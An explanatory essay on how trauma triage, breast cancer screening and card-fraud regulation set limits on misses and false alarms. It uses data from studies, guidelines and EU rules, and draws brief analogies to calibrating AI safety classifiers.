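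The capacity problem depends heavily on who counts as severely injured. Xiang and colleagues used an injury score of 16 or more. The top centres would have needed 12.1% more capacity to take only the missed patients with scores of 20 or more, and 6.2% more to take only those with scores of 25 or more. About three-quarters of the missed patients had scores from 16 to 19.

### Who counts as seriously injured

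The Injury Severity Score grades the damage to each region of the body, then adds the squares of the three highest grades. *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients* describes a patient with an open leg fracture and a partly collapsed lung that causes no symptoms. Each injury is graded 3, so the score is 9 + 9 = 18, which counts as severe. But a general hospital near a ski resort, with an orthopaedic surgeon and a general surgeon, could treat both injuries well, so the French trauma system in that study doesn't automatically count such a patient as undertriaged.

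The crew also cannot know the score, because doctors calculate it from the final diagnoses, typically after the patient has gone home. An alternative is to define a serious injury by the treatment the patient needed, such as an urgent operation or a blood transfusion. The two definitions often classify patients differently. Davis and colleagues cite a 1990 study of 814 patients in which 28% of those who needed such treatment had scores below 15. The second definition also has a weakness, because it depends partly on what the doctors chose to do. A trauma centre might operate on a patient whom another hospital would only observe.

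Davis and colleagues tested the score at their own trauma centre in Fresno, California. They looked at a later decision, whether the hospital calls its full trauma team. The College's 2014 manual introduced a method for judging this decision by the same injury score, the one that made the Swedish hospitals' triage seem to get worse. Staff in Fresno followed the College's criteria for calling the team in 99% of cases, but the method still gave 24% undertriage. The undertriaged patients made up 55% of the 2,282 who were severely injured.

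Most of these apparent misses seem to have done little harm. Of the 1,256 severely injured patients who never got the full team, 57 (under 5%) died, compared with 32% of those who got it. The surgeons judged that only three had waited too long for abdominal surgery without good reason. This suggests that staff had correctly sorted many of the patients the score counted as misses. It doesn't prove that the full team would have made no difference, because the patients without it were less badly hurt to begin with and the hospital was assessing its own work.

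By the same method, the full team's response was a false alarm for 848 patients, yet 112 of them died. Nearly all of those 112 arrived dead or dying, so doctors never completed the diagnoses that would have given them a high score.

Failing to call the full trauma team can still matter. Tignanelli (2018) found higher mortality among patients who met the College's minimum criteria for a full team but did not get one. Those criteria are a fairer standard than the injury score because staff could check them when the patient arrived.

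Changing the definition of major trauma can change the measured error rates more than most improvements in triage would. *Calculating trauma triage precision* applied several definitions to one group of patients. The number who qualified ranged from 132 to 641, undertriage from 12.9% to 28.4%, and overtriage from 57.5% to 89.4%. An AI developer who adopted a 5% ceiling on misses would face the same problem, because a narrow definition of a harmful request could make the same classifier look much better or worse.

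A ceiling on misses also gives every miss the same weight. Davis and colleagues cite an old estimate that 10% of patients with a score of 16 die. If 10% died at ordinary hospitals, and trauma centres prevented a quarter of those deaths, missing 40 such patients would lead to about one extra death. Missing 40 patients with worse injuries would lead to many more. Xiang and colleagues found that 54% of severely injured patients aged 85 and over were undertriaged, against 22% of those aged 18 to 54. But Newgard, Fischer and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether top trauma centres reduce deaths among older people. A system could therefore make the most progress towards 5% by missing fewer older patients, for whom the benefit is least certain.

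### False alarms when capacity runs out

The College tolerates overtriage on the assumption that the trauma centre has room. It warns that in a disaster with many casualties, overtriage can reduce survival and crews should keep it to a minimum. The surgeon Eric Frykberg compared ten terrorist bombings and found that mortality was higher where overtriage was higher. Ten is a small sample, and larger or more chaotic attacks could have raised both rates, but overtriage could also cause deaths directly by filling the trauma centre with patients who don't need it and delaying care for those who do.

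Suppose a hospital can examine 20 patients in the first hour and can't tell on arrival who is critical. If crews bring 10 critical patients and 10 with minor injuries, doctors see everyone in that hour. If crews bring 30 with minor injuries instead of 10, doctors see on average only 5 of the critical patients. The crews have missed nobody, but the extra false positives have delayed treatment for half the critical patients. Too many alerts from an AI monitor could similarly delay review of the serious ones.

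A false positive therefore matters little while there are spare beds and far more once patients have to queue, so the best threshold rises as the hospital fills. The national guidelines deal with this by excluding mass-casualty events, but the 5% and 35% limits do not adjust for an ordinary busy night.

### The 2021 revision

The most recent national guideline came from an expert panel that met in 2021 and included ambulance staff, emergency doctors and trauma surgeons. Reducing undertriage was one of its main aims, according to Newgard, Fischer and colleagues. The panel used five systematic reviews and feedback from 3,958 ambulance workers, many of whom found the old four-step procedure too complicated to use at the scene. The new version has two groups of criteria. Patients who meet any high-risk criterion should go to the highest-level trauma centre in the region, and those who meet only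 moderate-risk criteria should go to a trauma centre of any level, if one is available.

Individually, the criteria miss most serious injuries. A systolic blood pressure below 90 catches 19% of them, with a false positive rate of 5%. The panel added a heart rate (in beats per minute) higher than the systolic pressure as a criterion, which catches 37% with a false positive rate of 15%. Any one criterion is enough to send a patient to a trauma centre, so adding more can only raise recall and the number of false positives. For people aged 65 and over, the blood pressure threshold is 110, because it catches 13% to 29% of serious injuries in that group, compared with 4% to 5% at a threshold of 90.

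The panel was more careful with falls. Many older people are seriously injured by falls at home, but these falls are so common that a fall alone is a poor guide to how badly someone is hurt. Sending all of these patients to trauma centres would have caught more serious injuries but also caused a great deal of overtriage. The panel instead told crews to use their judgement when an older person falls and hits their head hard.

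It also changed the standard of evidence for adding a criterion. In 2011, at least 20% of the patients who met a new criterion had to have serious injuries. Because that percentage depends on the base rate, which varies between studies, the 2021 panel switched mainly to the likelihood ratio and required a value of at least 2. (A criterion could also qualify on a measure of its overall ability to separate serious from minor cases.)

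This makes studies easier to compare, but a fixed likelihood ratio implies a different cost ratio in each population. If 13% of patients have serious injuries, a criterion that barely qualifies selects a group in which 23% do, and flagging them makes sense if a miss is at least about 3 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. If the base rate is 5%, about 10% of the selected group have serious injuries, and a miss must be at least about 10 times as bad. The old 20% rule implied a ratio of 4 everywhere, so it was arguably better for deciding whom to send, though worse for comparing research.

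The panel left the targets at 5% for undertriage and 35% for overtriage. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues report undertriage of 14% to 34% and overtriage of 12% to 31%. With the newer denominator, crews therefore already meet the overtriage limit and have some room to send more patients to trauma centres. Undertriage exceeds its target partly because many crews don't use the current criteria. After the 2006 revision, only 17% of US states fully adopted the new guideline. In a study of six metropolitan regions, 36% of the criteria in use had been dropped from the national guideline or were never in it.

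The American College of Surgeons' *Field Triage Guidelines Performance Measures* track the share of patients meeting the triage criteria who reach a trauma centre, the share of high-risk patients who reach a Level I or II centre, and whether the crew warned the hospital in advance. For high-risk patients who went elsewhere, another measure records how far away the nearest suitable centre was. An ambulance service can calculate all of these from its own records, without waiting for a hospital's diagnosis.

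But none of the measures counts a seriously injured patient who met no criterion. A trauma centre's own records also leave out people who never arrive there. For this reason, *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center*, a 2026 study, warns against comparing its rate of nearly one in four with the College's 5%. Measuring undertriage properly requires linking ambulance records to diagnoses at every hospital in the region, including those not meant to receive seriously injured patients.

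## Cancer screening: recall bands and minimum yields

Breast screening programmes can count their misses more easily than ambulance services can, because cancer registries record a tumour whichever hospital diagnoses it. A programme can therefore look up cancers diagnosed after a normal mammogram but before the next screening round, which doctors call interval cancers. Programmes have used these data to set limits on missed cancers as well as on false alarms.

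### From mammogram to biopsy

The English programme invites women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. If the radiologists see something suspicious, the programme asks the woman back for more tests, which is called a "recall for assessment" (here, recall does not mean sensitivity). The clinic usually starts with more imaging. If that leaves doubt, doctors take a tissue sample with a needle, and occasionally a surgeon has to remove the suspicious tissue to diagnose it.

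A false positive does more harm the further it goes along this path. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* puts a European woman's chance of at least one false positive at about 20% if she attends every two years from 50 to 69, and her chance of having a biopsy because of one at 3%. In UK data, 2.3% of women with a false positive had a lumpectomy, an operation to remove part of the breast. Six months after a false positive, doctors had declared only 64% of the women free of cancer, and they took two years to clear them all.

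Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women who had received a false positive. Eighteen months after screening, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women with a normal result. Of the 30 who had a biopsy, 8 had breast pain and 10 had reduced sexual sensitivity. Seven of the 126 called the false positive the worst thing they had ever experienced. But most remembered it as one minor stress among many, and 98% would go for screening again.

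The English limits get stricter as the harm grows. Under the *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* (2024), a service should call back fewer than 90 of every 1,000 women at their first screen, and fewer than 1.5 per 1,000 should have open surgery that finds nothing malignant.

### Where the limits came from

American radiologists set their limits by expert judgement. In 2010 Patricia Carney and colleagues asked a panel of experienced radiologists to set minimum performance standards by the Angoff method, which examiners use to choose pass marks. Each expert estimates how a barely competent candidate would score. The panel then compares its estimates, looks at real results and revises. The radiologists decided that a colleague who called back fewer than 5% or more than 12% of women might need more training. They also wanted a sensitivity of at least 75% and a precision (the share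 of women called back who have cancer) of 3% to 8%.

The panel used the Angoff method, estimating how a barely competent radiologist would perform, so nobody had to say how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth. Because each measure was judged separately, a radiologist who called back 13% of women would fail even if she found unusually many cancers. Six breast-imaging experts later updated the criteria to judge the measures in combination. Clinics that can trace their missed cancers look at sensitivity together with the false positive rate. Those that can't trace them use the share of women called back, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women and the precision.

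England's breast screening programme lowered its recall ceiling from 10% to 9% for first screens and from 7% to 4% for later ones. It based the new limits on the spread of its services' results from 2016 to 2019 (*Breast screening supporting information*, 2026). Measures usually have an "acceptable" limit and a stricter "achievable" one. The table compares England's limits with the European limits given in *Introduction of organised mammography screening in tyrol* and with actual results from HSC Northern Ireland's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026).

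| Share of women recalled for assessment | First screen | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| US criteria | 5–12% | 5–12% |
| European limit, acceptable | under 7% | under 5% |
| European limit, desirable | under 5% | under 3% |
| English limit, acceptable | under 9% | under 4% |
| English limit, achievable | under 7% | under 3% |
| Northern Ireland, actual | 5.1% | 2.1% |

Europe's recall limit is looser for first screens, partly because radiologists have no earlier image to compare. For the same reason, England's minimum precision is 8% for first screens and 24% for later ones.

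That 24% is three times the American maximum. Part of the gap comes from the base rate, since more cancers build up over England's three-year screening interval than over the one or two years between American screens. But American radiologists also recall a much larger share of women. A radiologist with Northern Ireland's 2.1% recall rate would be well below the American minimum, and a typical American radiologist would be far above the English maximum. Both sets of limits describe normal practice in their own country, and neither is calculated from the consequences of errors.

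Basing limits on existing results makes them realistic. Northern Ireland easily meets England's ceilings, whereas hardly any trauma system meets the surgeons' 5% limit on misses. But the limits may then drift. If services respond to a ceiling by calling back fewer women, and the programme bases the next ceiling on those results, the ceiling will keep falling even though nobody has decided that false alarms matter more than before.

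### Why calling back too few women is also a fault

A service could meet any maximum recall rate by recalling only women with the most obvious tumours. The American criteria prevent this by setting a minimum recall rate. England sets no minimum, but each service must find at least as many invasive cancers as the programme expects for women of the ages it screens. The expected number comes from an old Swedish trial, and the programme has since raised it by 20% because breast cancer has become more common.

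England also caps the rate of interval cancers at 0.65 per 1,000 women screened in the first year after a mammogram, 1.40 in the second and 1.65 in the third, or 3.7 per 1,000 in total. Because a single service has so few of these cancers, the programme recommends combining at least three years of data. A service that starts missing more cancers may therefore not find out for several years. Precision gives an earlier warning. *Breast screening supporting information* cautions that very high precision may mean a service is calling back only women with obvious cancers and missing smaller ones.

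Yield can be low even when radiologists miss few cancers. In the first year of organised screening in Tyrol, Austria, radiologists called back 3.1% of women aged 50 to 69, comfortably within the European limit. They found cancer at 2.3 times the rate expected without screening, below the European minimum of 3 times. Only two interval cancers appeared in the following year, well within the limit for misses, so the yield may have been low because there were fewer cancers to find, rather than because radiologists were too cautious about calling women back.

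Larger data sets do suggest that very low recall rates cause some women to miss an early diagnosis. *Study fewer recalls mean higher interval cancer rates* describes an analysis of 5.1 million UK screens. On average, services called back 4.56% of women, and 3.1 per 1,000 later had an interval cancer. Services that called back fewer women had higher interval cancer rates, and the researchers estimated that avoiding one interval cancer would take 80 to 84 extra recalls. RSNA's *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* reports that Elizabeth Burnside, one of the researchers, used this finding to argue for a minimum recall rate.

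The estimate comes from comparing services that may differ in other ways, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen if one service recalled more women. It is also higher than the 18 to 35 false positives per extra cancer that van der Waal and colleagues estimated for Dutch radiologists. This is expected, because many of the cancers found by extra recalls would not have caused symptoms before the next screening round.

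Above a certain recall rate, calling back more women finds few additional cancers. In a model of English screening, detection of invasive cancers and the more dangerous early ones reaches 99% of its maximum when services call back 7% of women at first screens and 4% at later ones. The English limits are close to both figures, although the programme derived them from the spread of services' results. Northern Ireland's 2.1% is well below the rate at which detection levels off, so its services could perhaps find more cancers by calling back more women.

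### Probability thresholds for biopsy and referral

Some cancer guidelines set a threshold for the individual patient's risk instead of a limit on the overall results. American radiologists report mammograms using BI-RADS, a system from the American College of Radiology. If a finding is probably harmless, with at most a 2% chance of cancer, the radiologist usually recommends another scan in about six months. Above 2%, the radiologist usually recommends a biopsy.

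By the threshold formula, a 2% biopsy threshold implies that failing to biopsy one cancer is as bad as 49 needless biopsies. This is a high ratio, given that waiting usually means a six-month delay. England's programme, by contrast, tells doctors to reach a diagnosis at the first assessment if they possibly can, because being told to come back later causes significant anxiety. It aims for fewer than 0.25% of screened women to be told this.

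In 2015 NICE chose a 3% chance of cancer as the threshold for urgently referring people who go to their family doctor with symptoms. Its previous guidance had no single figure, but few recommendations covered symptoms with less than a 5% chance of cancer. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, described the draft guidance as a cut from 5% to 3% and reported that experts expected more referrals.

NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015) explains why the committee chose a 3% threshold. The committee gave most weight to patients' views. A lower threshold would speed up more diagnoses, but the committee also considered the cost of the tests, their side effects and the anxiety they cause. It found no good economic studies to guide the choice, but agreed that 3% would not overwhelm services. NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* later described the approach as pragmatic and based on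 consensus.

NICE applied the 3% to each symptom or combination of symptoms. The weakest symptom that qualifies therefore brings in 97 people without cancer for every 3 with it, which is where the cost ratio of about 32 needless referrals per missed case comes from. At 5%, the ratio would have been 19. (A "missed" patient often gets a diagnosis later by another route, so the 32 is really the price of avoiding a delay.)

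The committee had no formula for costs, but its exceptions mostly follow the logic of the cost rule. It accepted a lower threshold for children, who have more years of life to gain from a cure, but did not set a number. It also accepted a lower threshold for simple tests that a family doctor can order, since a false positive on these has less serious consequences. It decided against a lower threshold for the deadliest cancers because there was little evidence that earlier diagnosis would help for many of them.

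Vague symptoms such as fatigue were harder to deal with because the risk might not reach 3% for any one cancer but could for all cancers combined. The committee added up the risks across cancers and reviewed any symptom whose total came to 2% or more. It chose 2% because it thought missing studies made the totals too low. A developer with a separate threshold for each kind of misuse could have the same problem with a request that is slightly suspicious in several ways.

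Lowering the threshold further might add fewer referrals than the ratios suggest. In a study of 11 cancers using the records of about 150,000 patients, only 8% more consultations met a 2% threshold than a 3% one. At 1%, the number more than doubled. NICE could therefore lower its threshold from 3% to 2% with only a modest increase in referrals, although the implied ratio would rise from 32 to 49.

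The American threshold for a needle biopsy is lower than the English one for a referral, which is odd because a biopsy is more invasive than most first appointments. The patients and health systems differ, but the main reason is probably that two committees made separate judgements. Comparing these thresholds does not give a general rule for how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.

### How many false alarms the public would accept

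People who bear the consequences of both false positives and missed cancers may weigh them differently from experts. For *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (2000), Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues surveyed 479 American women with no history of breast cancer. Of these women, 63% said they would accept 500 or more false positives for each life saved, and 37% said they would accept 10,000 or more. The actual number was probably between 30 and 200. Women who had already had a biopsy for a false positive were just as tolerant.

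The highest answers are hard to take literally. The researchers assumed that screening 1,000 women for 12 years saves between 2 and 6 lives. Even at 2 lives, 10,000 false positives per life saved would mean 20 for each woman, who would have only 12 mammograms if she went every year. The respondents were probably expressing a strong wish to find cancer rather than stating how many false positives they would accept to save a life. They were also wealthier and better educated than average, and almost all were white.

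In a European survey of 1,018 women that used a more realistic trade-off, more than 60% would accept a 20% false positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, according to *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*. That is about 7 false positives per cancer found. This ratio is a minimum for what they would tolerate, because they were accepting an offer rather than stating their limit, and many might have accepted far more.

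Both surveys suggest that most women would not object to current numbers of false alarms. They are less useful for choosing a threshold, because they can't show whether finding a cancer is worth 35 false positives or the 162 that Abbey and colleagues estimated.

### Overdiagnosis

*The Challenges of Screening Mammography in Racial/Ethnic Minority Populations* defines overdiagnosis as the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms without screening. This differs from a false positive, where the woman eventually learns that she doesn't have cancer. An overdiagnosed woman has cancer, usually has surgery or other treatment for it, and never finds out that she didn't need the treatment.

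When screening finds a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, the diagnosis still raises the programme's number of cancers found, its sensitivity and its precision, so a minimum yield can reward overdiagnosis. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they counted every request that broke a written rule as a harm prevented, including requests from curious people who would never have acted on the answer.

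Much of the concern is about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells in the milk ducts that may or may not become an invasive cancer. England requires services to find at least 0.5 non-invasive cancers per 1,000 women at first screens and 0.6 at later ones. According to the standards, there is no firm evidence that finding these cancers reduces deaths, and some experts regard it as overdiagnosis. The programme's policy is to find as many as possible until trials settle the question.

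A higher recall rate makes this problem worse. In the English model, detection of low- and intermediate-grade DCIS, the kinds least likely to become dangerous, keeps rising with the recall rate. At later screens, each one-point increase in the rate leads to the detection of another 0.18 cases per 1,000 women screened, or about one for every 55 extra recalls. Above a recall rate of 4%, these cases make up most of the additional cancers found. This strengthens the case for a ceiling on the recall rate, which also limits false alarms.

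Only 6% of the women in the American survey knew about DCIS. Once Schwartz and colleagues had explained it, 60% wanted to take it into account when deciding about screening, compared with 38% for false positives.

Estimates of overdiagnosis per life saved vary widely. BHMA's *Breast cancer screening* compares two. An independent UK panel estimated that screening 200 women from age 50 to 70 saves one life and overdiagnoses three women. The Nordic Cochrane Centre, a research group that reviews medical evidence, estimated that screening 2,000 women for 10 years saves one life and overdiagnoses ten. The Nordic estimate of overdiagnosis is higher per life saved but lower per woman screened, at 5 per 1,000 over 10 years compared with the UK panel's 15 per 1,000 over about 20. The two groups disagree mainly about how many lives screening saves.

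Overdiagnosis raises the best threshold because it lowers the average value of finding a cancer. Suppose finding a dangerous cancer is worth 100 false positives, and treating a harmless one does as much damage as 20 false positives. If all the extra cancers are dangerous, the threshold is about 1%. If a quarter are harmless, the average value falls to 70 and the threshold rises to 1.4%. If three-quarters are harmless, the average value falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 9%.

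Prostate screening is the clearest case of overdiagnosis changing official advice. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against screening men of any age with the usual blood test, which measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA). It judged that screening prevented at most about one death per 1,000 men over a decade, while many men became impotent or incontinent after treatment for cancers that would never have troubled them.

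In 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force changed its advice on PSA screening for prostate cancer. It now advised men aged 55 to 69 to decide for themselves after talking to a doctor, but still recommended against screening from the age of 70. Longer follow-up of a large European trial had shown that screening prevented about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 men and reduced the number of cancers that spread. More men with low-risk cancers were also choosing active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it grows. A positive result was therefore less likely to lead to unnecessary surgery, even though the test was no more accurate.

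### AI-supported mammography

AI may help screening programmes find more cancers without calling back many more healthy women. MASAI, in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, as far as its researchers knew. It assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores. Radiologists made the final decision about every woman, so they could overrule the AI, much as a second-stage AI classifier can overrule a first-stage one.

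Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set their error tolerances in advance for the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They would accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, in view of the work it might save. By the trial's eventual figures, that meant accepting about 19 extra interval cancers to save 48,444 readings, or one for roughly every 2,600 readings. They also set a safety minimum of 3 cancers found per 1,000 women, which they checked after 80,000 women had enrolled. That minimum was lenient, since the AI group could have found 40% fewer cancers than the 5.1 per 1,000 found by standard screening and still passed.

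In the end, it found more. The table combines the screening results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with the two-year follow-up from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

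| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for assessment | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

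Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only 7 more false positives. Lowering the threshold alone could not have done this, because at the Dutch rate of 35 false positives per extra cancer, finding 76 more cancers would have added about 2,700 false positives.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its 20% limit but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Even with AI, screening missed about one cancer in five by this measure, far more than the 5% miss rate that trauma surgeons aim for. Many of these cancers were probably impossible to see at the time, since in earlier studies only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

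Overdiagnosis is the main open question. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 might have been found at the next screening round or later, or might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that AI found no additional low-grade DCIS, and that it found 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the standard-reading group. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tend to grow slowly. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to about 77%, and its lead over standard reading could easily be due to chance. The next screening round should help settle this, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI merely detected the additional ones early.

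Radiologists did much to keep false positives down. The system labelled 1.2% of mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. They all worked at one Swedish unit with an unusually low recall rate, so less selective radiologists might get more false positives from the same software.

Other studies have had mixed results. In a Spanish study described by Hernström and colleagues, adding AI to double reading raised detection from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women and the share of women called back from 6.2% to 6.6%. The study compared the women with earlier patients instead of assigning them at random, and AI saved no reading time. In Swedish and Hungarian studies that tested AI and standard reading on the same women, detection rose by only 4% to 5%. Replacing one of the two radiologists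 with AI reduced false positives in the Swedish study, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening.

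## Fraud detection: limits on losses

A breast screening programme can take three years to learn which cancers it missed. A bank usually learns about a missed fraud much sooner, because the customer reports a payment she didn't make. The bank also knows how much money she lost. Regulators and card companies can therefore limit fraud as a share of all payments, rather than the share of frauds that a bank misses.

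### How a bank scores a payment

An online card payment involves two banks or payment firms: the issuer, which gave the customer her card, and the acquirer, which handles payments for the merchant. Either can use software to estimate the risk of fraud. Under the European Union's article on *Transaction risk analysis*, a firm that wants to let low-risk payments through unchecked must give each payment a risk score. The score must reflect the customer's past spending, any unusual pattern in the payment and, in some cases, where the payer and payee are.

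A payment with a low score usually goes straight through. If the score is higher, the bank can decline the payment or challenge the customer to prove who she is, for example with a password and a code sent to her phone. This challenge, formally called strong customer authentication, is the equivalent of the further test in Pauker and Kassirer's model. It takes most honest customers only a few seconds, although some give up and the merchant loses the sale. A wrongful decline is worse, because the customer can't fix it by entering a code.

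When a fraud gets through, the customer normally gets her money back if she reports it. *Strong customer authentication for payments* (2017), by the consumer group BEUC, points out that she may not notice a run of small payments, in which case she pays for them herself. Between the two banks, the acquirer generally bears the loss if it chose to skip the challenge, according to an industry analysis on Finextra, a financial technology site. This gives the acquirer a good reason to be careful. But most of the harm from false positives falls on merchants and customers, and a bank that declines a payment often never learns whether the customer was honest. Banks, unlike AI developers, can therefore count their misses more easily than their false positives.

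### The European limit on fraud losses

European payment firms must normally verify a customer's identity when she pays online. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a firm skip this step for a low-risk payment if the firm's recent fraud rate is at or below a "reference fraud rate". The payment must also be below a certain size, and the firm's real-time check must have found no warning signs, such as malware or abnormal spending.

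The reference rates are stricter for larger payments. The last column applies them to a hypothetical firm that handles €200 million of online card payments in 90 days.

| Largest payment that can skip the challenge | Reference rate for cards | Reference rate for credit transfers | Card fraud allowed per €200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €260,000 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €120,000 |
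| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €20,000 |

The article on *Calculation of fraud rates* defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90-day period. Fraud counts in full even if the firm recovers the money. The calculation includes payments made with or without customer authentication, and an auditor has to check it.

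Suppose the invented firm loses €100,000 to card fraud in 90 days. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can skip the challenge for low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud then rises to €130,000, the rate is 0.065%, which is over the 0.06% limit for that band. Under the article on *Cessation of exemptions based on transaction risk analysis*, the firm must immediately tell the regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the firm must go back to challenging customers who pay between €100 and €250. It can still skip the challenge for smaller payments, because 0.065% is below their limit of 0.13%. To get the larger band back, it must have one quarter at or below 0.06% and show the regulator the evidence.

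So a firm that misses too much fraud automatically has to check more customers. Trauma systems that exceed the surgeons' limit on misses face no similar requirement. However, under the European procedure, a firm can stay above the limit for half a year before it has to add checks. That delay is tolerable for card fraud, where each loss is small and usually refundable, but it would be far too long for an AI safeguard if a single miss could be catastrophic.

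The fraud rate is roughly the base rate of attempted fraud multiplied by the miss rate, with both measured by value. If criminals attempt fraud worth 0.5% of payments and a firm stops 90% of it, the fraud rate is 0.05%. If attempts double, the firm has to stop 94% to keep the fraud rate from exceeding 0.06%. A firm with a limit on losses therefore needs better detection when attacks become more common, whereas a firm with only a fixed cap on false positives doesn't. A firm whose customers attract very few criminals could meet the limit on losses with a poor detector or without one.

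Because the calculation leaves out false positives, a firm could keep its fraud rate low by challenging nearly everyone. The regulation relies on commercial pressure to prevent this, since merchants don't want to lose sales and can move to another acquirer. The reward for a low fraud rate also helps, because it is permission to challenge fewer people.

The limits also don't determine where a firm should set the threshold for an individual payment. The reference rates fall as payments get larger, like the thresholds in Elkan's example, but faster than the sums at stake require. At these rates, the average loss is 13 cents on a €100 payment (0.13%) and 15 cents on a €250 payment (0.06%), but only 5 cents on a €500 payment (0.01%).

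### Where the numbers came from

The European Banking Authority, which drafted the rules, listed an exemption for low-risk payments as a possibility in its first discussion paper, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But its draft of August 2016 required a challenge for nearly all online payments above €10. Payment firms saw this as a step backwards, according to the research firm Aite-Novarica, because merchants were already offering one-click payments and using risk analysis to control fraud. In February 2017 the Authority published a new draft, which raised the limit to €30 and added the reference fraud rates.

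BEUC wanted the Commission to delete the new exemption. It complained that the Authority had not explained where the rates came from, whether they were above or below actual fraud rates, or what share of payments would escape the challenge. BEUC argued that if more than half did, the law requiring the challenge would lose its substance. It also objected that the limits were looser for cards than for credit transfers. In the final regulation, the card limit is nearly nine times as high as the credit transfer limit for payments up to €100, and twice as high for payments up to €500.

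The published rate of British card fraud in 2015 was 0.08%, but this divided fraud on remote payments by all card payments, including those in shops. The Finextra analysis excluded shop payments and orders by post or telephone, and estimated a rate of about 0.12%, just under the 0.13% limit for payments up to €100. The average British firm could therefore probably have used that exemption straight away. It would have had to halve its fraud rate to reach the €250 band and cut it by more than 90% to reach the €500 band. The €100 limit was close to normal practice, like England's limits for breast screening.

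BEUC also objected that two customers could make identical payments and only one would face a challenge, because their banks had different fraud rates. It thought this broke the law's criteria, since both payments carried the same risk. This objection is less convincing, because a payment is safer if the bank handling it is good at spotting fraud. A low fraud rate is some evidence of that, although it may also mean the bank has had few attacks. The European Banking Authority later confirmed that only the firm that skips the challenge needs a low enough fraud rate, partly because the two firms in a payment aren't expected to know each other's rates.

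In June 2017, the European Banking Authority (2017) opposed the European Commission's plan to require the use of statutory auditors, who normally certify accounts and may know little about payment security. It also opposed a new exemption, with no fraud limit, for some corporate payments, and said it had no evidence that those payments were less risky. It proposed exempting them only if their fraud rate was at most 0.005%. The Commission accepted the Authority's wording on auditors but kept its own approach to corporate payments, under which national regulators decide whether a payment system is secure enough.

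The final regulation required the Authority to review the thresholds using the new fraud data. This is a sensible way to treat numbers that nobody had fully justified, because the rule itself requires collecting the evidence needed to revise them.

In 2026 the EU is close to replacing the law behind these rules. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted the new package on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). *Ue*, an Italian agency report by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, says the new regulation will take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication. Banks will have to refund customers tricked by criminals posing as the bank, subject to some conditions.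 Payment firms will also be liable if they fail to use certain fraud-prevention tools (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor). These changes shift more of the losses from missed fraud to the firms that could have prevented it.

### Card-network limits on merchants

Visa sets its own limits for merchants and acquirers. According to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025), the limits apply to the number of fraud reports and disputes (payments contested by customers) divided by the number of settled payments. This ratio counts cases rather than money, so a $5 fraud counts as much as a $5,000 one. It also includes disputes that don't involve fraud, such as those over goods that never arrived.

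The limit for merchants was 2.2% from June 2025. Visa (2025) announced a cut to 1.5% on 1 April 2026 in the Asia-Pacific region, Canada, Europe and the United States. In these regions the limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes. A merchant with 100,000 payments would reach 1,500 cases and 1.5% at the same time, while one with 50,000 payments could have a ratio of nearly 3% without a breach. Small merchants therefore get more leeway, perhaps because a few unlucky cases can push up their ratio.

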